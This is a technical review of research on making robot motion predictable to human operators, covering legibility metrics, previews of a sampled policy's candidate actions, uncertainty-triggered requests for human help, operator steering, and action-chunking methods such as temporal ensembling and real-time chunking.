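### Predictable and legible motion

Roboticists studied how to make robot motion easier to anticipate well before diffusion policies became common. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility, which people often treat as the same property, can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they know the robot's goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion. Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot has to pick up the one on the right. Reaching straight for it is predictable,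 but swinging out to the right is more legible because observers can rule out the other bottle sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score both properties using a cost C, which is low for motions that an observer would consider efficient. The predictability of a complete trajectory ξ is

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

For legibility, they calculate how likely each possible goal G is after the robot has moved along a path ξ from its start S to a point Q:

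P(G | ξ) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C[ξ] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here P(G) is the probability of goal G before the robot moves, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. The formula compares how much of a detour the motion would be for each goal. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the motion, weighted toward early moments.

Suppose the cost is the length of the path in centimetres, and the hand starts 50 centimetres from each of two bottles. After moving ten centimetres, it is 40 from the right-hand bottle and 42 from the left-hand one. The hand has made no detour if it is heading for the right-hand bottle, but a two-centimetre detour if it is heading for the left-hand one. The odds in favour of the right-hand bottle are therefore e² to one, or about seven to one.

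An operator who knows that the arm is reaching for a bottle behind a box needs to predict the route, so predictability matters more than legibility. But the predictability score exp(−C) does not fully describe a policy with two routes, because two equally short routes get the same high score even though the operator can only expect one at a time.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the scores with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a simulated dot, a robot called HERB or a human hand reaching for one of two objects. In the predictability test, participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the actual motion matched it. On a seven-point scale, they rated the paths designed to be predictable 0.8 points higher than the legible ones, but path type explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. In the legibility test, participants stopped the video when they thought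 they knew the goal. They scored higher for speed and accuracy combined when they watched the legible paths (6.75 compared with 5.73), but path type again explained only about 2% of the variation.

For HERB, the "predictable" path matched people's expectations no better than the legible one. Some participants had drawn straight lines and others paths that curved out to the side. In a small follow-up, five people each imagined a different motion. One expected HERB to avoid knocking over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. People who haven't seen a robot move may therefore disagree about what it will do, even if its path never varies. Experience with the robot could correct many of these expectations.

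Motion meant to be informative can also alarm people. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggerated movements helped people recognise the robot's goal up to a point, but further exaggeration confused them and lowered their confidence. In their 2014 paper, they suggest that observers may then stop comparing possible goals and start to believe that the robot is malfunctioning. An operator who believed this would have a reason to take over.

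### Predicting the rest of a plan

Operators often know what a robot has to do but not in what order, as with the simulated robot that loaded a cup first on some runs and a bowl first on others. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable if someone who knows the overall goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the rest. They calculate the probability of a correct inference as

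P_t = exp(−β · c(rest)) / Σ exp(−β · c(r))

where c(rest) is the cost of the robot's actual remaining actions, the sum runs over every possible way r of finishing the task, and β is how strongly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Because the formula compares a plan with its alternatives, two equally short routes past a box score 0.5 each.

A robot can sometimes make the rest of its plan easier to predict by starting less efficiently. Suppose it has to visit several targets, and β is 1. If it goes to the nearest target first, the two best ways to finish are 10 and 10.5 metres long, and an observer will expect the shorter one with 62% probability. If it goes to another target first, the two best ways to finish are 11 and 14 metres long, and the probability rises to 95%.

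In an online experiment, 200 people predicted the routes of simulated robots through five or six targets. Each participant saw the robot visit none, one or two targets, then clicked the remaining ones in the order they expected. One robot always took the shortest route. Another chose the route that should be easiest to predict after one target, and a third did the same for two targets. The formula's probabilities of a correct prediction had a correlation of 0.87 with how often people were right in each layout. People who saw one target predicted best with the robot that had planned for one.

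People were not always happy with a robot they could predict well. Those who saw two targets tended to predict best with the robot that had planned for two, but some found its first moves misleading or odd. People who saw fewer targets than the robot had planned for could be harsher, and one wanted to "beat this robot against a wall".

Fisac and colleagues then had 14 people work with a real robot that visited five targets. The participants steered a smaller robot to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth targets before the first robot got there, so they had to predict its order. They completed the task significantly more often when the robot planned its order to be predictable after the first target than when it took the shortest route. Twelve of the 14 also preferred working with the predictable robot, and ratings of the collaboration averaged 0.87 points higher. Dragan (2015) similarly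 reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that predictable and legible motion improved performance, trust and comfort in a physical task that people shared with a robot.

The planners that Fisac and colleagues used would choose the same route every time for a given layout, so people could in principle learn to predict that route, unlike the next action sampled from a random policy.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) offers a simpler definition, in which predictability is inversely proportional to the number of ways the observer thinks the robot could finish. A 50/50 policy and a 98/2 policy would be equally predictable to an operator who knows both routes. An operator who had never seen the rare route would count only one way to finish, so the policy would get the highest possible score even though that operator was most at risk of a surprise.

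Pagliarani and colleagues measure predictability as the average log-probability per step that an observer would assign to the robot's complete motion. They also recommend reporting rare and extreme behaviour, because an average can hide a rare event and a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal runs.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating what people expect by collecting demonstrations of how they would do the task themselves. These estimates could mislead if the demonstrations were evenly split between left and right. Each side would have an estimated probability of 50%, so a policy that always went left would get the same score for its choice of side as one that went left half the time, even though an operator would soon find the always-left policy much easier to predict. Pagliarani and colleagues also propose adjusting the estimates using people's interventions, but that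 would help here only if operators intervened more often on one side than the other.

### Experiments with less predictable robots

*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) varied a robot's predictability separately from how well it explained itself and how legible its behaviour was. Each of the 322 participants saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station, with each quality either high or low, and then rated how transparent the robot seemed.

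The effect sizes here are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside. Explanations had the largest effect on overall transparency (0.18), followed by predictability (0.08) and legibility (0.03). Predictability also affected trust in the robot's performance, but had no significant effect on trust in its morals.

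Making the behaviour more predictable had an effect of 0.07 on answers to the questions about predictability, while adding explanations had an effect of 0.12. Explanations can apparently make a robot seem more predictable even when its behaviour has not changed. The study cannot show whether explanations made people's predictions more accurate, because participants made no predictions and each saw only one story. In a second experiment, 901 people watched videos of a real robot, and perceived transparency differed by nearly two standard deviations, which is a very large effect. But the videos varied transparency as a whole, so the effect of predictability alone is unknown.

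*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) gave people repeated experience with the same robot. Thirty participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car while an autonomous car tried to merge into their lane. Each participant went through 20 merges with each of three controllers for the autonomous car. One yielded predictably, another was designed to keep drivers unsure whether it would yield, and the third switched between these strategies.

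On a seven-point scale, median trust was 5 for the predictable controller, 3 for the one that switched and 2 for the unpredictable one. Comfort followed the same order, with medians of 5, 4 and 2. When asked whether they could anticipate the car's next move, participants gave the predictable controller a median of 6 and the switching one a 4. Kendall's W for trust was 0.23, where 0 means no agreement between participants' rankings of the controllers and 1 means complete agreement.

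Drivers also took advantage of the predictable car, letting it merge less readily as the runs went on. They stayed more cautious with the other two controllers. But the unpredictable controller was also more assertive, so either quality could explain the lower ratings and the drivers' caution.

Mun and colleagues tried to separate the effects of assertiveness and unpredictability in simulation. The simulated driver advanced about as far with a predictable but assertive controller as with the yielding one, and much further than with the unpredictable one. This suggests that unpredictability made the driver hold back. However, they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when it was unsure about the other car, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would react. They also did not collect trust ratings for the assertive but predictable controller.

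The participants were sharing a road with the robot and could not take control of it. Their low trust may not carry over to an operator who can stop the arm at any time, but an operator who does distrust the robot can easily act on that distrust by stopping it.

### Could variation keep operators alert?

Variation might also help operators stay attentive. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people monitored automation better when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. They linked the poorer monitoring to complacency, in which people check a system too little because it seems dependable. By the same reasoning, an operator might watch a robot arm more closely if it sometimes goes right than if it always goes left.

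But reliability is how often a system does its job correctly, while the action mode is how it does the job. A policy could take the same route every time and still fail on a third of its morning runs and none of its afternoon runs. Another might never fail, even though it splits its runs evenly between two routes. The 1993 result concerns variation in reliability, like the first policy's.

People may also learn opposite lessons from the two kinds of variation. They learn that a system is worth checking if its reliability falls from time to time, but if an arm often takes a different route without any harm, they may learn not to worry about unusual motion and then miss a fault that begins the same way. However, the cautious drivers in the merging experiment suggest that people can become more careful around a hard-to-predict robot even when it does not fail, although its assertiveness may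 have been the reason for their caution.

None of these experiments varied how a learned policy samples its actions and then measured operators' predictions or takeovers. The claim that random action modes lead to worse takeovers is therefore an inference. The limit on prediction is mathematically certain, and the studies by Fisac and colleagues show that people work better with a robot whose next steps they can predict. Neither establishes how much sampling affects real operators, which probably depends on how different the routes look and how well the operator knows them.

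Researchers could test whether varied routes confuse operators or keep them alert by using one trained policy in a task where two routes succeed equally often. Some operators would supervise the policy with fresh random noise on each run, and others would see only runs that took the same route. Both groups would predict the route before each run, and the researchers would introduce the same faults in both conditions. If varied routes mainly confuse people, the first group should interrupt more sound runs or react later to faults. If variation keeps people alert, that group should catch more faults. Pagliarani and colleagues call for repeated studies that measure surprise and intervention. Such studies would also show whether any difference between the groups fades as operators gain experience.

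## Showing operators the candidate actions

An operator can't predict which way a 50/50 policy will go, but the policy generates an action chunk before the arm moves, so a screen could show the operator the start of the route first. The computer can also sample the policy many times for the same observation to reveal what else the robot might do. The action chunks generated for one observation, before the robot executes any of them, are called candidate actions.

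A complete system would sample many chunks, sort them into a few groups, and show or describe one option from each group. A person or a program would then choose one, and the robot would carry it out.

### From 100 samples to six options

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes FOREWARN, a system that does all of this without a person. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up a cup. The arm's diffusion policy learned from 50 demonstrations of grasping the cup by the handle and 50 of grasping it by the rim, with a finger touching the inside. If the cup holds water for a guest, only the handle grasp is acceptable.

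FOREWARN samples 100 plans of 64 actions each, about four seconds of motion at 15 commands a second, and reduces them to six options. In their main text, Wu and colleagues say they do this with non-maximum suppression, which keeps one plan and discards others close to it. But in their appendix, they describe clustering, which groups paths of similar shape and uses the average path of each group as the option.

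A trained network called a world model then predicts what would happen if the robot carried out each option. A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, turns each prediction into a short description, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle." The same model compares the six descriptions with the instruction and chooses a plan, which the robot executes.

Without this selection, the policy succeeded in 30% of trials with the cup, 20% with a bag of crisps, and 10% with a fork that it had to put in a bowl. FOREWARN raised these rates to 80%, 70% and 70%. Each figure comes from at most 20 trials, but the gains are large. The researchers then changed the instructions, for example by saying that the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot should hold the rim instead. FOREWARN still succeeded in 60% to 80% of trials. A simpler program trained to classify predicted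 outcomes as successes or failures matched FOREWARN on the original instructions but succeeded in only 0% to 20% of trials with the new ones.

An operator could read the same descriptions, but in a separate test on the cup and the bag, they matched what the robot did only 82% of the time. If errors were independent, all six descriptions would be correct about 30% of the time. The vision-language model in this test dates from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. But Wu and colleagues traced most of the system's failures to the world model, and in those cases a better vision-language model would still describe the wrong outcome. Drawing the planned path on a camera image would avoid errors in the wording, but the operator would have to work out what the path leads to.

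### What grouping can hide

The cup demonstrations contained only two kinds of grasp, so some of the six options will usually be variations on the same grasp or failed attempts at it. Duplicates do little harm when a program makes the choice, but an operator with only a second to decide would do better with two clearly different pictures.

Averaging the paths in a group is safe only if they all follow the same route. Suppose a group wrongly combines 20 passes to the left of the box with two to the right. The average path would run about 16 centimetres left of the centre instead of 20, and the right-hand route would disappear from the display. Showing a real sample from the group, such as the one closest to the average, keeps the path realistic but still leaves out the right-hand route.

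The clustering method in FOREWARN's appendix also allows for differences in speed when it compares paths. This is useful when two grasps differ only in how fast the arm moves. But it could group reaching for a moving object now with waiting for its next pass, and the operator would want to know which to expect.

With enough samples, a display could also show how likely each option is. If 90 of 100 samples go left, the probability of going left is about 90%, give or take three percentage points. An action mode with a probability of 2% has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, but only an 18% chance in ten. A computer can draw these samples from a stored observation before the shift starts, so the operator can see a rare mode without waiting for it to appear in a real run. Engineers could use them to train operators, although the probabilities apply only to that observation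 and to the part of the motion that the chunk covers.

### Letting a program choose

A program can choose only from the candidate actions the policy generates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that FOREWARN assumes at least one candidate plan is suitable and cannot detect when none is.

The benefit also depends on how much the candidates differ in the respects that matter. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) tested a navigation policy on 60 routes, three times each. In one version, a program chose among the policy's own candidate paths by ranking them against a list of priorities, without altering the paths. The average distance driven over lawns fell from 9.2 metres to 7.0, but the average number of successful routes rose only from 44.3 to 48.0 out of 60, which is within the variation between repeats.

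A vision-language model can also make a bad choice with high confidence. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* warns that this overconfidence can make the robot perform worse when the instruction is ambiguous or the policy cannot do the task. Its system executes an action if confidence is high, asks a question in words if the instruction is unclear, and requests an intervention if it judges the policy incapable. An operator would then handle only the cases the system could not settle.

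### Asking for help when the candidates disagree

A robot can use disagreement among its candidate actions to decide when to ask for help. The variance of the sampled actions, the obvious measure of disagreement, can be low when the robot needs help. He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, measured this variance for a simulated robot that had to put one cup inside another. It was highest while the arm approached the first cup, which the robot could pick up without help. It was low during the insertion, when the robot often failed and its outputs fell into two separate groups.

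They also tried a measure of disagreement between successive chunks, similar to the one used by the STAC monitor. It gave high scores when the arm reversed direction for a good reason, such as lifting an object it had just reached for. It also rose too late to prevent mistakes like knocking over a cup.

Their own method looks inside the diffusion policy. The policy outputs positions for the gripper, so the computer can treat any nearby position as a possible action. It picks many positions within a small radius of the gripper and asks the network which noise it would remove from each. The answers are arrows that point towards where the policy would send the gripper next. The computer then sorts the arrows into groups by fitting mixtures of normal distributions with different numbers of groups and keeping the best fit. The uncertainty score is

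U = D + α · V

where V is the average variance within the groups, α is a constant and D measures how far the groups point in different directions:

D = Σ (1 − cos θ_ij) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of groups, θ_ij is the angle between the average arrows of groups i and j, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. With two groups, D is 2 if they point in opposite directions, 1 if they are at right angles, and 0.015 if they are ten degrees apart.

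He and colleagues describe choosing the number of groups in the fitting step by likelihood, which is a weakness because a mixture with more groups can always fit at least as well. If the fit splits one of two opposite groups into two halves that point the same way, D falls from 2 to 1.33, even though the policy's choice has not changed.

The robot asks for help when U exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the 95th percentile of scores on data held back from training. An operator then steers with a keyboard for four steps before the robot checks U again. In simulated cup stacking, where full runs averaged 148 steps, the robot needed an average of 5.4 steps of help per run to succeed every time, compared with 21.2 for the best alternative method. In four tasks on a real robot, operators controlled about 8.3% of the steps.

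In one simulated task, the robot had to open one of three drawers. Each drawer appeared in a third of the training data, and the policy received no indication of which one to open. In 100 unaided runs, it opened the bottom drawer 85 times, the middle one 15 times and the top one never. When an operator was available, the robot requested help when it had to choose a drawer, then finished the task once the operator had moved the gripper towards the right one. On average, the operator helped for eight steps in a run of about 115.

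### Matching the request to the problem

Steering the arm is more work than necessary if the only question is "left or right?". Hagenow and Shah (2025), in *REALM*, developed a method that decides which kind of help to request. The robot can carry on alone, offer a choice between options, ask for corrections in one direction of movement, or hand over full control. REALM samples 50 possible motions and estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help. For a choice between groups, the estimate is

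h(after choice) = Σ (n_i/n) · h(C_i)

where n_i of the n samples fall into group C_i, and h is the differential entropy, which is larger when samples are more spread out.

An earlier example compared two separate routes past a box with one sloppy motion that had the same standard deviation, about 20 centimetres. With two routes, each with two centimetres of scatter, the entropy is 2.8 before the operator chooses a route and 2.1 after. With the sloppy motion, modelled as a single broad normal distribution, the entropy is 4.4 before the operator picks the left or right half and 3.7 after. The choice lowers the entropy by 0.7 in both cases, but it leaves the robot with a clear path only in the first. In the second, the operator would do better to steer. REALM also lowers the score of each kind of help according to how much work it requires.

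Hagenow and Shah first tested REALM in a simulation where they had built in the uncertainty, so they knew which kind of help was right. REALM detected every upcoming choice between paths. It continued without help in 86% of the steps that needed none, and chose the right kind of help in 81% of the steps that needed corrections and 87% of those that needed full control. Many errors occurred at transitions between kinds of uncertainty. Mode collapse caused many of the rest, because the policy's samples were too similar and REALM therefore underestimated the need for help.

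Ten people then used REALM with a real arm that had to pick up a part, fit it into a holder and drop it in a red or blue bin according to its colour. The policy had no camera, so only the person could see the colour. At the bins, a red light signalled that participants should press one of two buttons, for left or right. They did not see the planned paths.

All ten participants completed the task both with REALM and with a simpler system that gave them full control whenever the variance was high. REALM required significantly less time and less input, and seven participants preferred it. Those who preferred the simpler system liked having more control and only one way to help. The study supports asking a simple question when the policy faces a simple choice, but it doesn't show whether seeing the paths would have helped.

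Both methods can make the robot request help it doesn't need. If an arm can safely pass a box on either side, its candidate actions will differ on every run, even though either side would work. Hagenow and Shah assume that variation in the policy generally calls for human input, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails when the demonstrations contain several valid paths. The robot could instead choose a side and tell the operator, who would avoid a surprise without having to make a decision.

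Checking for disagreement among the candidates can also miss failures in which they all share the same small error. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, argue that large robot policies often understand the task but fail at moments of contact, such as a grasp or a release. Their system therefore requests help when a wrist camera shows that contact is near and the policy is about to open or close the gripper. A message on the screen and a vibration in the joystick signal that the control mode has changed, but they don't show which action mode the policy was about to use.

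### Choosing an action mode directly

An operator can show the robot which way to go instead of waiting for a list of options. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (2024), a person's input steers a trained policy without retraining it. According to the paper, simply pulling the diffusion process towards the input can produce motions unlike anything the policy has learned. The robot could then go the way the operator asked but move less well.

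Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, let the operator draw a path on the camera image, mark a target point or give a rough direction. A small model turns this input into a draft chunk, and the robot's main policy refines it. In the basic version, the computer mixes the draft a with random noise ε,

x = (1 − γ) · a + γ · ε

and the policy then removes the noise in its usual way. At γ = 0 the robot executes the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 the policy ignores the draft. The system raises γ with each new chunk, so the operator's input dominates at first and the policy gradually takes over.

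The full version finds part of the noise by running the policy's own calculation backwards from the draft, a method from *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering* (2026). In that paper's examples, the resulting motion resembled a nearby action mode of the policy rather than exactly matching the requested direction. A rough nudge meant to make the robot put a bowl on a plate could instead lead it to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, because both were reasonable actions under the policy.

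Zou and colleagues tested RoboPrompt on a robot that picked up bread and put it in a pot, the left toaster or the right toaster. Each destination had 46 demonstrations, all with the same written instruction. Without steering, the three policies they tested favored some destinations over others, and some runs failed before the bread reached a destination. The table gives the share of interventions after which the robot moved in the requested direction, followed by average task progress.

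| Policy | Followed the direction | Progress, unsteered | Steered to left toaster | Steered to right toaster | Steered to pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.4% | 59.6% | 77.5% | 72.4% | 89.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 97.1% | 46.5% | 71.3% | 64.8% | 58.0% |
| FastWAM | 100% | 46.2% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 52.3% |

The robot almost always went where the person pointed, but it was much less reliable at finishing the task. FastWAM followed every direction but averaged only 52% to 62% progress. Operators had to intervene two to five times per run on average, so one choice at the start was not enough.

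Six first-time users tried a bread-insertion task after a five-minute introduction. They made about as much progress as experienced users but had to intervene more often. The researchers suggest that people who know the policy can anticipate and prevent its failures, while newcomers have to correct them afterwards. If so, even a very simple steering method works better for an operator who can predict the robot.

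Chan and Kao turned the token replacement described earlier into a six-direction keyboard control for policies that generate action tokens. Using more of the operator's tokens left the policy less room to refine the motion. With six tokens instead of two, the ratio of the straight-line distance to the length of the arm's actual path fell from 0.66 to 0.56, and the arm tended to overshoot.

They then asked seven people to help a robot with two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close the drawer. The success rate rose from 10% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time fell from 74 seconds to 42. In the second, the robot had to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate temporarily. The policy has no memory of earlier steps and never completed the swap alone. It completed 16.7% of the required moves without help and 93.8% with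 it.

These are large gains, but Chan and Kao compared steering only with letting the robot act on its own. Full manual control might have done as well. Operators also see the effect of a key press only when the arm moves, so they can correct a surprising choice but get no warning of it.

### Telling people what the robot will do

Robots can also announce a motion without offering a choice. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) has robots describe their planned movements aloud. The system draws the planned path on a camera image, using colours for speed and force, and a vision-language model interprets the picture. A second language model then writes one sentence for each part of the motion, including anything the person needs to do. From the second sentence on, the robot starts each movement halfway through its announcement.

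Sixteen people tried the system with robots that fed them, wiped their arm with a dry cloth and simulated shaving it. Each person completed 18 trials and compared CoRI's descriptions with simple scripted sentences and with silence. They felt significantly more confident about predicting the robot's next action with CoRI, and their ratings were close to the maximum of seven. However, the researchers did not test whether people's predictions were correct. An earlier study of robot transparency found that explanations can make a robot seem more predictable even when its behaviour stays the same.

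CoRI also needs the whole path in advance. Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't support learned policies that generate short stretches of action, partly because the language models are too slow. They suggest running the policy in a simulator first, but if the policy samples its actions, the simulated and real runs could follow different routes.

Other researchers have used lights, screens and projections on the floor or the workspace to show what a robot is about to do. Some give people augmented-reality headsets, which display the planned motion in three dimensions over the real scene. A headset could show the operator both routes past the box, drawn in the space the arm would move through, which is easier to judge than a sentence. But as with speech, the display is only useful if the robot follows the path it shows.

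The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, will soon require some machines to tell operators what they plan to do. Its section on ergonomics, reproduced by the firm Certifico, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why".

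The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. An amendment passed in 2026 is meant to align it better with the EU's AI Act, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, so manufacturers should check the amended text. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a policy that stops learning before it leaves the factory. The quoted passage also does not specify how far ahead a machine must announce its actions, which is the difficult part for a policy that draws a new chunk of actions every half-second.

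### When a preview misleads

None of these studies showed operators the candidate paths of a sampled policy and tested whether the operators' predictions improved. A badly designed preview could make predictions worse in several ways.

The simplest mistake is to show the operator one sample and then draw another for the robot to execute. If the policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, the two samples go to the same side only 82% of the time. An operator who always guessed "left" would be right 90% of the time, so this preview is worse than no preview. The computer has to store the chunk it displays and send that same chunk to the robot.

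Even an accurate preview covers only the current chunk. In the π0.5 tests described earlier, a preview of the whole 50-action chunk would include 40 actions that the robot might never perform, and the next chunk the policy sampled could take the other route. In Hagenow and Shah's study, the robot executed the full predicted path after each button press, which took it past the point where the routes divided. Keeping the robot on the chosen plan for longer requires changing how the policy generates later chunks.

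A preview can also be too short. If two routes begin almost identically, a display that covers less than a second may show them as a single line. REALM has to look several steps ahead for the same reason.

Previews take time as well. FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to describe its six options and choose one, during which an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel more than 90 centimetres. The robot therefore has to wait or prepare the options in advance, and the scene may change before it acts. A person would need more time to look and decide. Suppose an operator supervises ten robots, and each needs one choice every 30 seconds. A request would arrive every three seconds on average, and if each took three seconds to answer, the operator would have no time left to watch for faults.

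When a policy has collapsed to one action mode, all 100 samples may go left, and the screen will show a single option. This predicts the arm's motion well, but going left may not be safe. If there is a crate on the left, as in the earlier example, every candidate may lead into it, and a system that alerts the operator only when candidates differ would give no alert. An operator who took the agreement for confidence might not intervene.

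The same display would help after retraining, which can switch the side a collapsed policy usually takes. An operator used to the arm passing on the left would see the right-hand path on the screen before the first run.

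## Committing to a plan

A preview of the left-hand route is accurate only until the policy replans, because the next chunk may go right. Engineers can make such a switch less likely by having the robot carry out more of each chunk before replanning, average the old and new plans, or pick a new plan that resembles the old one. The policy can also build the new plan partly from the old one. All of these methods can also keep a robot on a plan that no longer suits the scene.

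### Carrying out more of each chunk

The simplest way to keep a robot committed to a plan is to lengthen its execution horizon, the number of actions it carries out before planning again, since it cannot change its plan partway through those actions. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, points out that carrying out k actions at a time divides the number of decisions in a task by k. A 400-step task takes 400 decisions if the robot plans one action at a time, but only eight if it carries out 50 at a time, which leaves seven opportunities to change plans.

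Committing to a plan makes a robot slower to react. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu and colleagues measured this in a very simple simulation, where a demonstrator moves along a line of eleven positions and pauses for several steps in the middle. When every forward move worked, a policy that carried out ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20% of the moves failed at random, carrying out five actions at a time worked best, and when 40% failed, replanning after every action worked best.

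The same trade-off appeared in Push-T. Without disturbances, a token-based policy succeeded in 64.0% of runs when it carried out several actions at a time and 48.9% when it replanned after every action. Under the strongest disturbances, the figures were 13.0% and 29.5%. A longer horizon also makes the joins between chunks less frequent, but it doesn't make the chunks agree where they meet.

### Does consistency explain why chunks work?

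Researchers often credit the success of action chunks to temporal consistency, which means keeping successive actions on one plan. In August 2026, Lazzati and colleagues tested this explanation and found that most of their tasks did not require temporal consistency. On LIBERO, a policy that drew a new sample at every step did at least as well as one that used ordinary chunks, provided it acted on images several steps old. A version of π0.5 trained further on LIBERO gave a similar result.

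Lazzati and colleagues offer other explanations for why chunks help. The policy predicted a demonstrator's action best from the image ten steps, or about half a second, earlier. An older image is also more likely to resemble the training data, because the robot has had less time to drift into unfamiliar states. Finally, a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from images of many different ages, and they argue that this works like combining several models.

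Results from Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion, support this last explanation. Ordinary chunks succeeded in 75.2% of runs, while a policy that always used images of the same age succeeded in 51.6%. Choosing the age at random for every action raised success to 71.8%, even though this version had no plan to keep to.

These policies mostly had one action mode, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks with a real choice of actions. Consistency did matter on robots that take 50 to 60 commands a second. The tests also measured only success. A robot that alternates between two good routes might succeed as often as one that keeps to a single route, but would be much harder for an operator to predict.

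### Averaging the old plan and the new

Temporal ensembling, which also comes from the work on ACT, averages the actions that successive chunks predict for the same moment. With two overlapping chunks, the robot carries out

a = λ · a_new + (1 − λ) · a_old

where λ is the weight of the new prediction, often 0.5. This smooths out small position gaps between chunks. But averaging a left-hand plan with a right-hand one sends the arm into the box.

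Liu and colleagues found that averaging helped on several of seven simulated tasks but lowered success on two. Black and colleagues built 12 simulated tasks that involve fast movements such as throwing and catching, and took the demonstrations for each from six separately trained experts. Averaging did poorly on these tasks even when the policy needed no time to compute.

On a real two-armed robot that averaged its plans, adding 100 milliseconds to the computing time made the motion oscillate so strongly that it triggered the protective stop. An operator would see the robot shake and halt, even if each plan was sound on its own.

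Averaging can also fail when there is no choice of route. On the Tool Hang task, Lazzati and colleagues found that averaging predictions from images of different ages succeeded 42.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% for picking one prediction at random. Their policies rarely had distinct action modes, so conflicting routes are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Choosing the sample closest to the old plan

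Bidirectional decoding lets a robot replan after every action without averaging. At each step, the policy draws a batch of candidate chunks, and the computer measures how far each one departs from the plan it chose a step earlier:

L_B = Σ ρ^τ · ‖a_new(t + τ) − a_old(t + τ)‖

The sum runs over the future steps τ that both plans cover, and ρ is a number below 1 that gives distant steps less weight. The candidate with the lowest L_B continues the old plan most closely. Because every candidate comes from the policy, the robot never has to execute a mixture of two routes.

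This works well when the routes are equally likely. With 16 candidates and an even split, the chance that none of them continues on the current side is about 1 in 65,000. It works less well when the robot has started on a rare route, which an operator would already find unusual. Suppose the policy goes left 90% of the time, the arm has started right, and its movement has not yet changed the odds. There is then an 18.5% chance that all 16 candidates go left and the robot has to turn back. Doubling the number of candidates to 32 lowers this to 3.4%.

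Matching the old plan could also keep the robot on a bad one. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second score, which compares each candidate with other samples:

L_F = (1/N) · (Σ distance to good samples − Σ distance to poor samples)

N is the number of samples. The good samples come from the fully trained policy, and the poor ones come from a version saved early in training. Before calculating L_F, the computer discards reference samples that differ too much from the old plan. The robot then follows the candidate with the lowest sum of L_B and L_F.

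Across seven simulated tasks, bidirectional decoding raised a diffusion policy's success rate by a relative 32% when the policy replanned after every action. Adding temporal ensembling raised the gain to 46%, perhaps because the old and new plans usually followed the same route and were safe to average. When a real robot had to pick up a moving cup, bidirectional decoding succeeded twice as often as the alternatives.

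In the Push-T tests, the success rate when replanning after every action rose from 48.9% to 54.4% without disturbances, and from 29.5% to 31.7% under the strongest disturbances. Drawing 16 candidates instead of one doubled the computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a small policy but harder to accept for a large one.

### Fixing the actions already due

A robot that keeps moving while its policy computes will carry out part of the old plan whatever the new one contains. If computing takes δ seconds and each action lasts Δt seconds, the number of actions already due is

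d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In real-time chunking, Black and colleagues fix these d actions and have the policy fill in the rest of the new chunk to fit them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. At each denoising step, the computer estimates what the finished chunk will be, compares it with the old plan and pushes it closer. The weight of this push on action i, counting from zero, is

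W_i = 1 if i < d

W_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1) if d ≤ i < H − s

W_i = 0 if i ≥ H − s

where H is the length of the chunk, s is the execution horizon and c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1). Take a chunk of 16 actions with d = 4 and s = 5. The first four actions have a weight of 1. Over the next seven, the weight falls from 0.71 to 0.01, so the policy is increasingly free to depart from the old plan. The old plan did not cover the last five, so their weight is 0.

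The gradual decline matters because when Black and colleagues fixed only the actions already due, the new chunk could still switch to another route, especially when d was small.

The researchers tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on six real tasks for a two-armed robot, such as lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. The full comparison took 480 runs and 28 hours of robot time. Real-time chunking completed more of the task per unit of time than either temporal ensembling or a robot that stopped to compute between chunks. An extra delay of 200 milliseconds did not slow it down. It also finished tasks sooner than the stopping robot even when the pauses were not counted, which the researchers attribute to fewer mistakes and retries. They did not report how often the robot changed routes.

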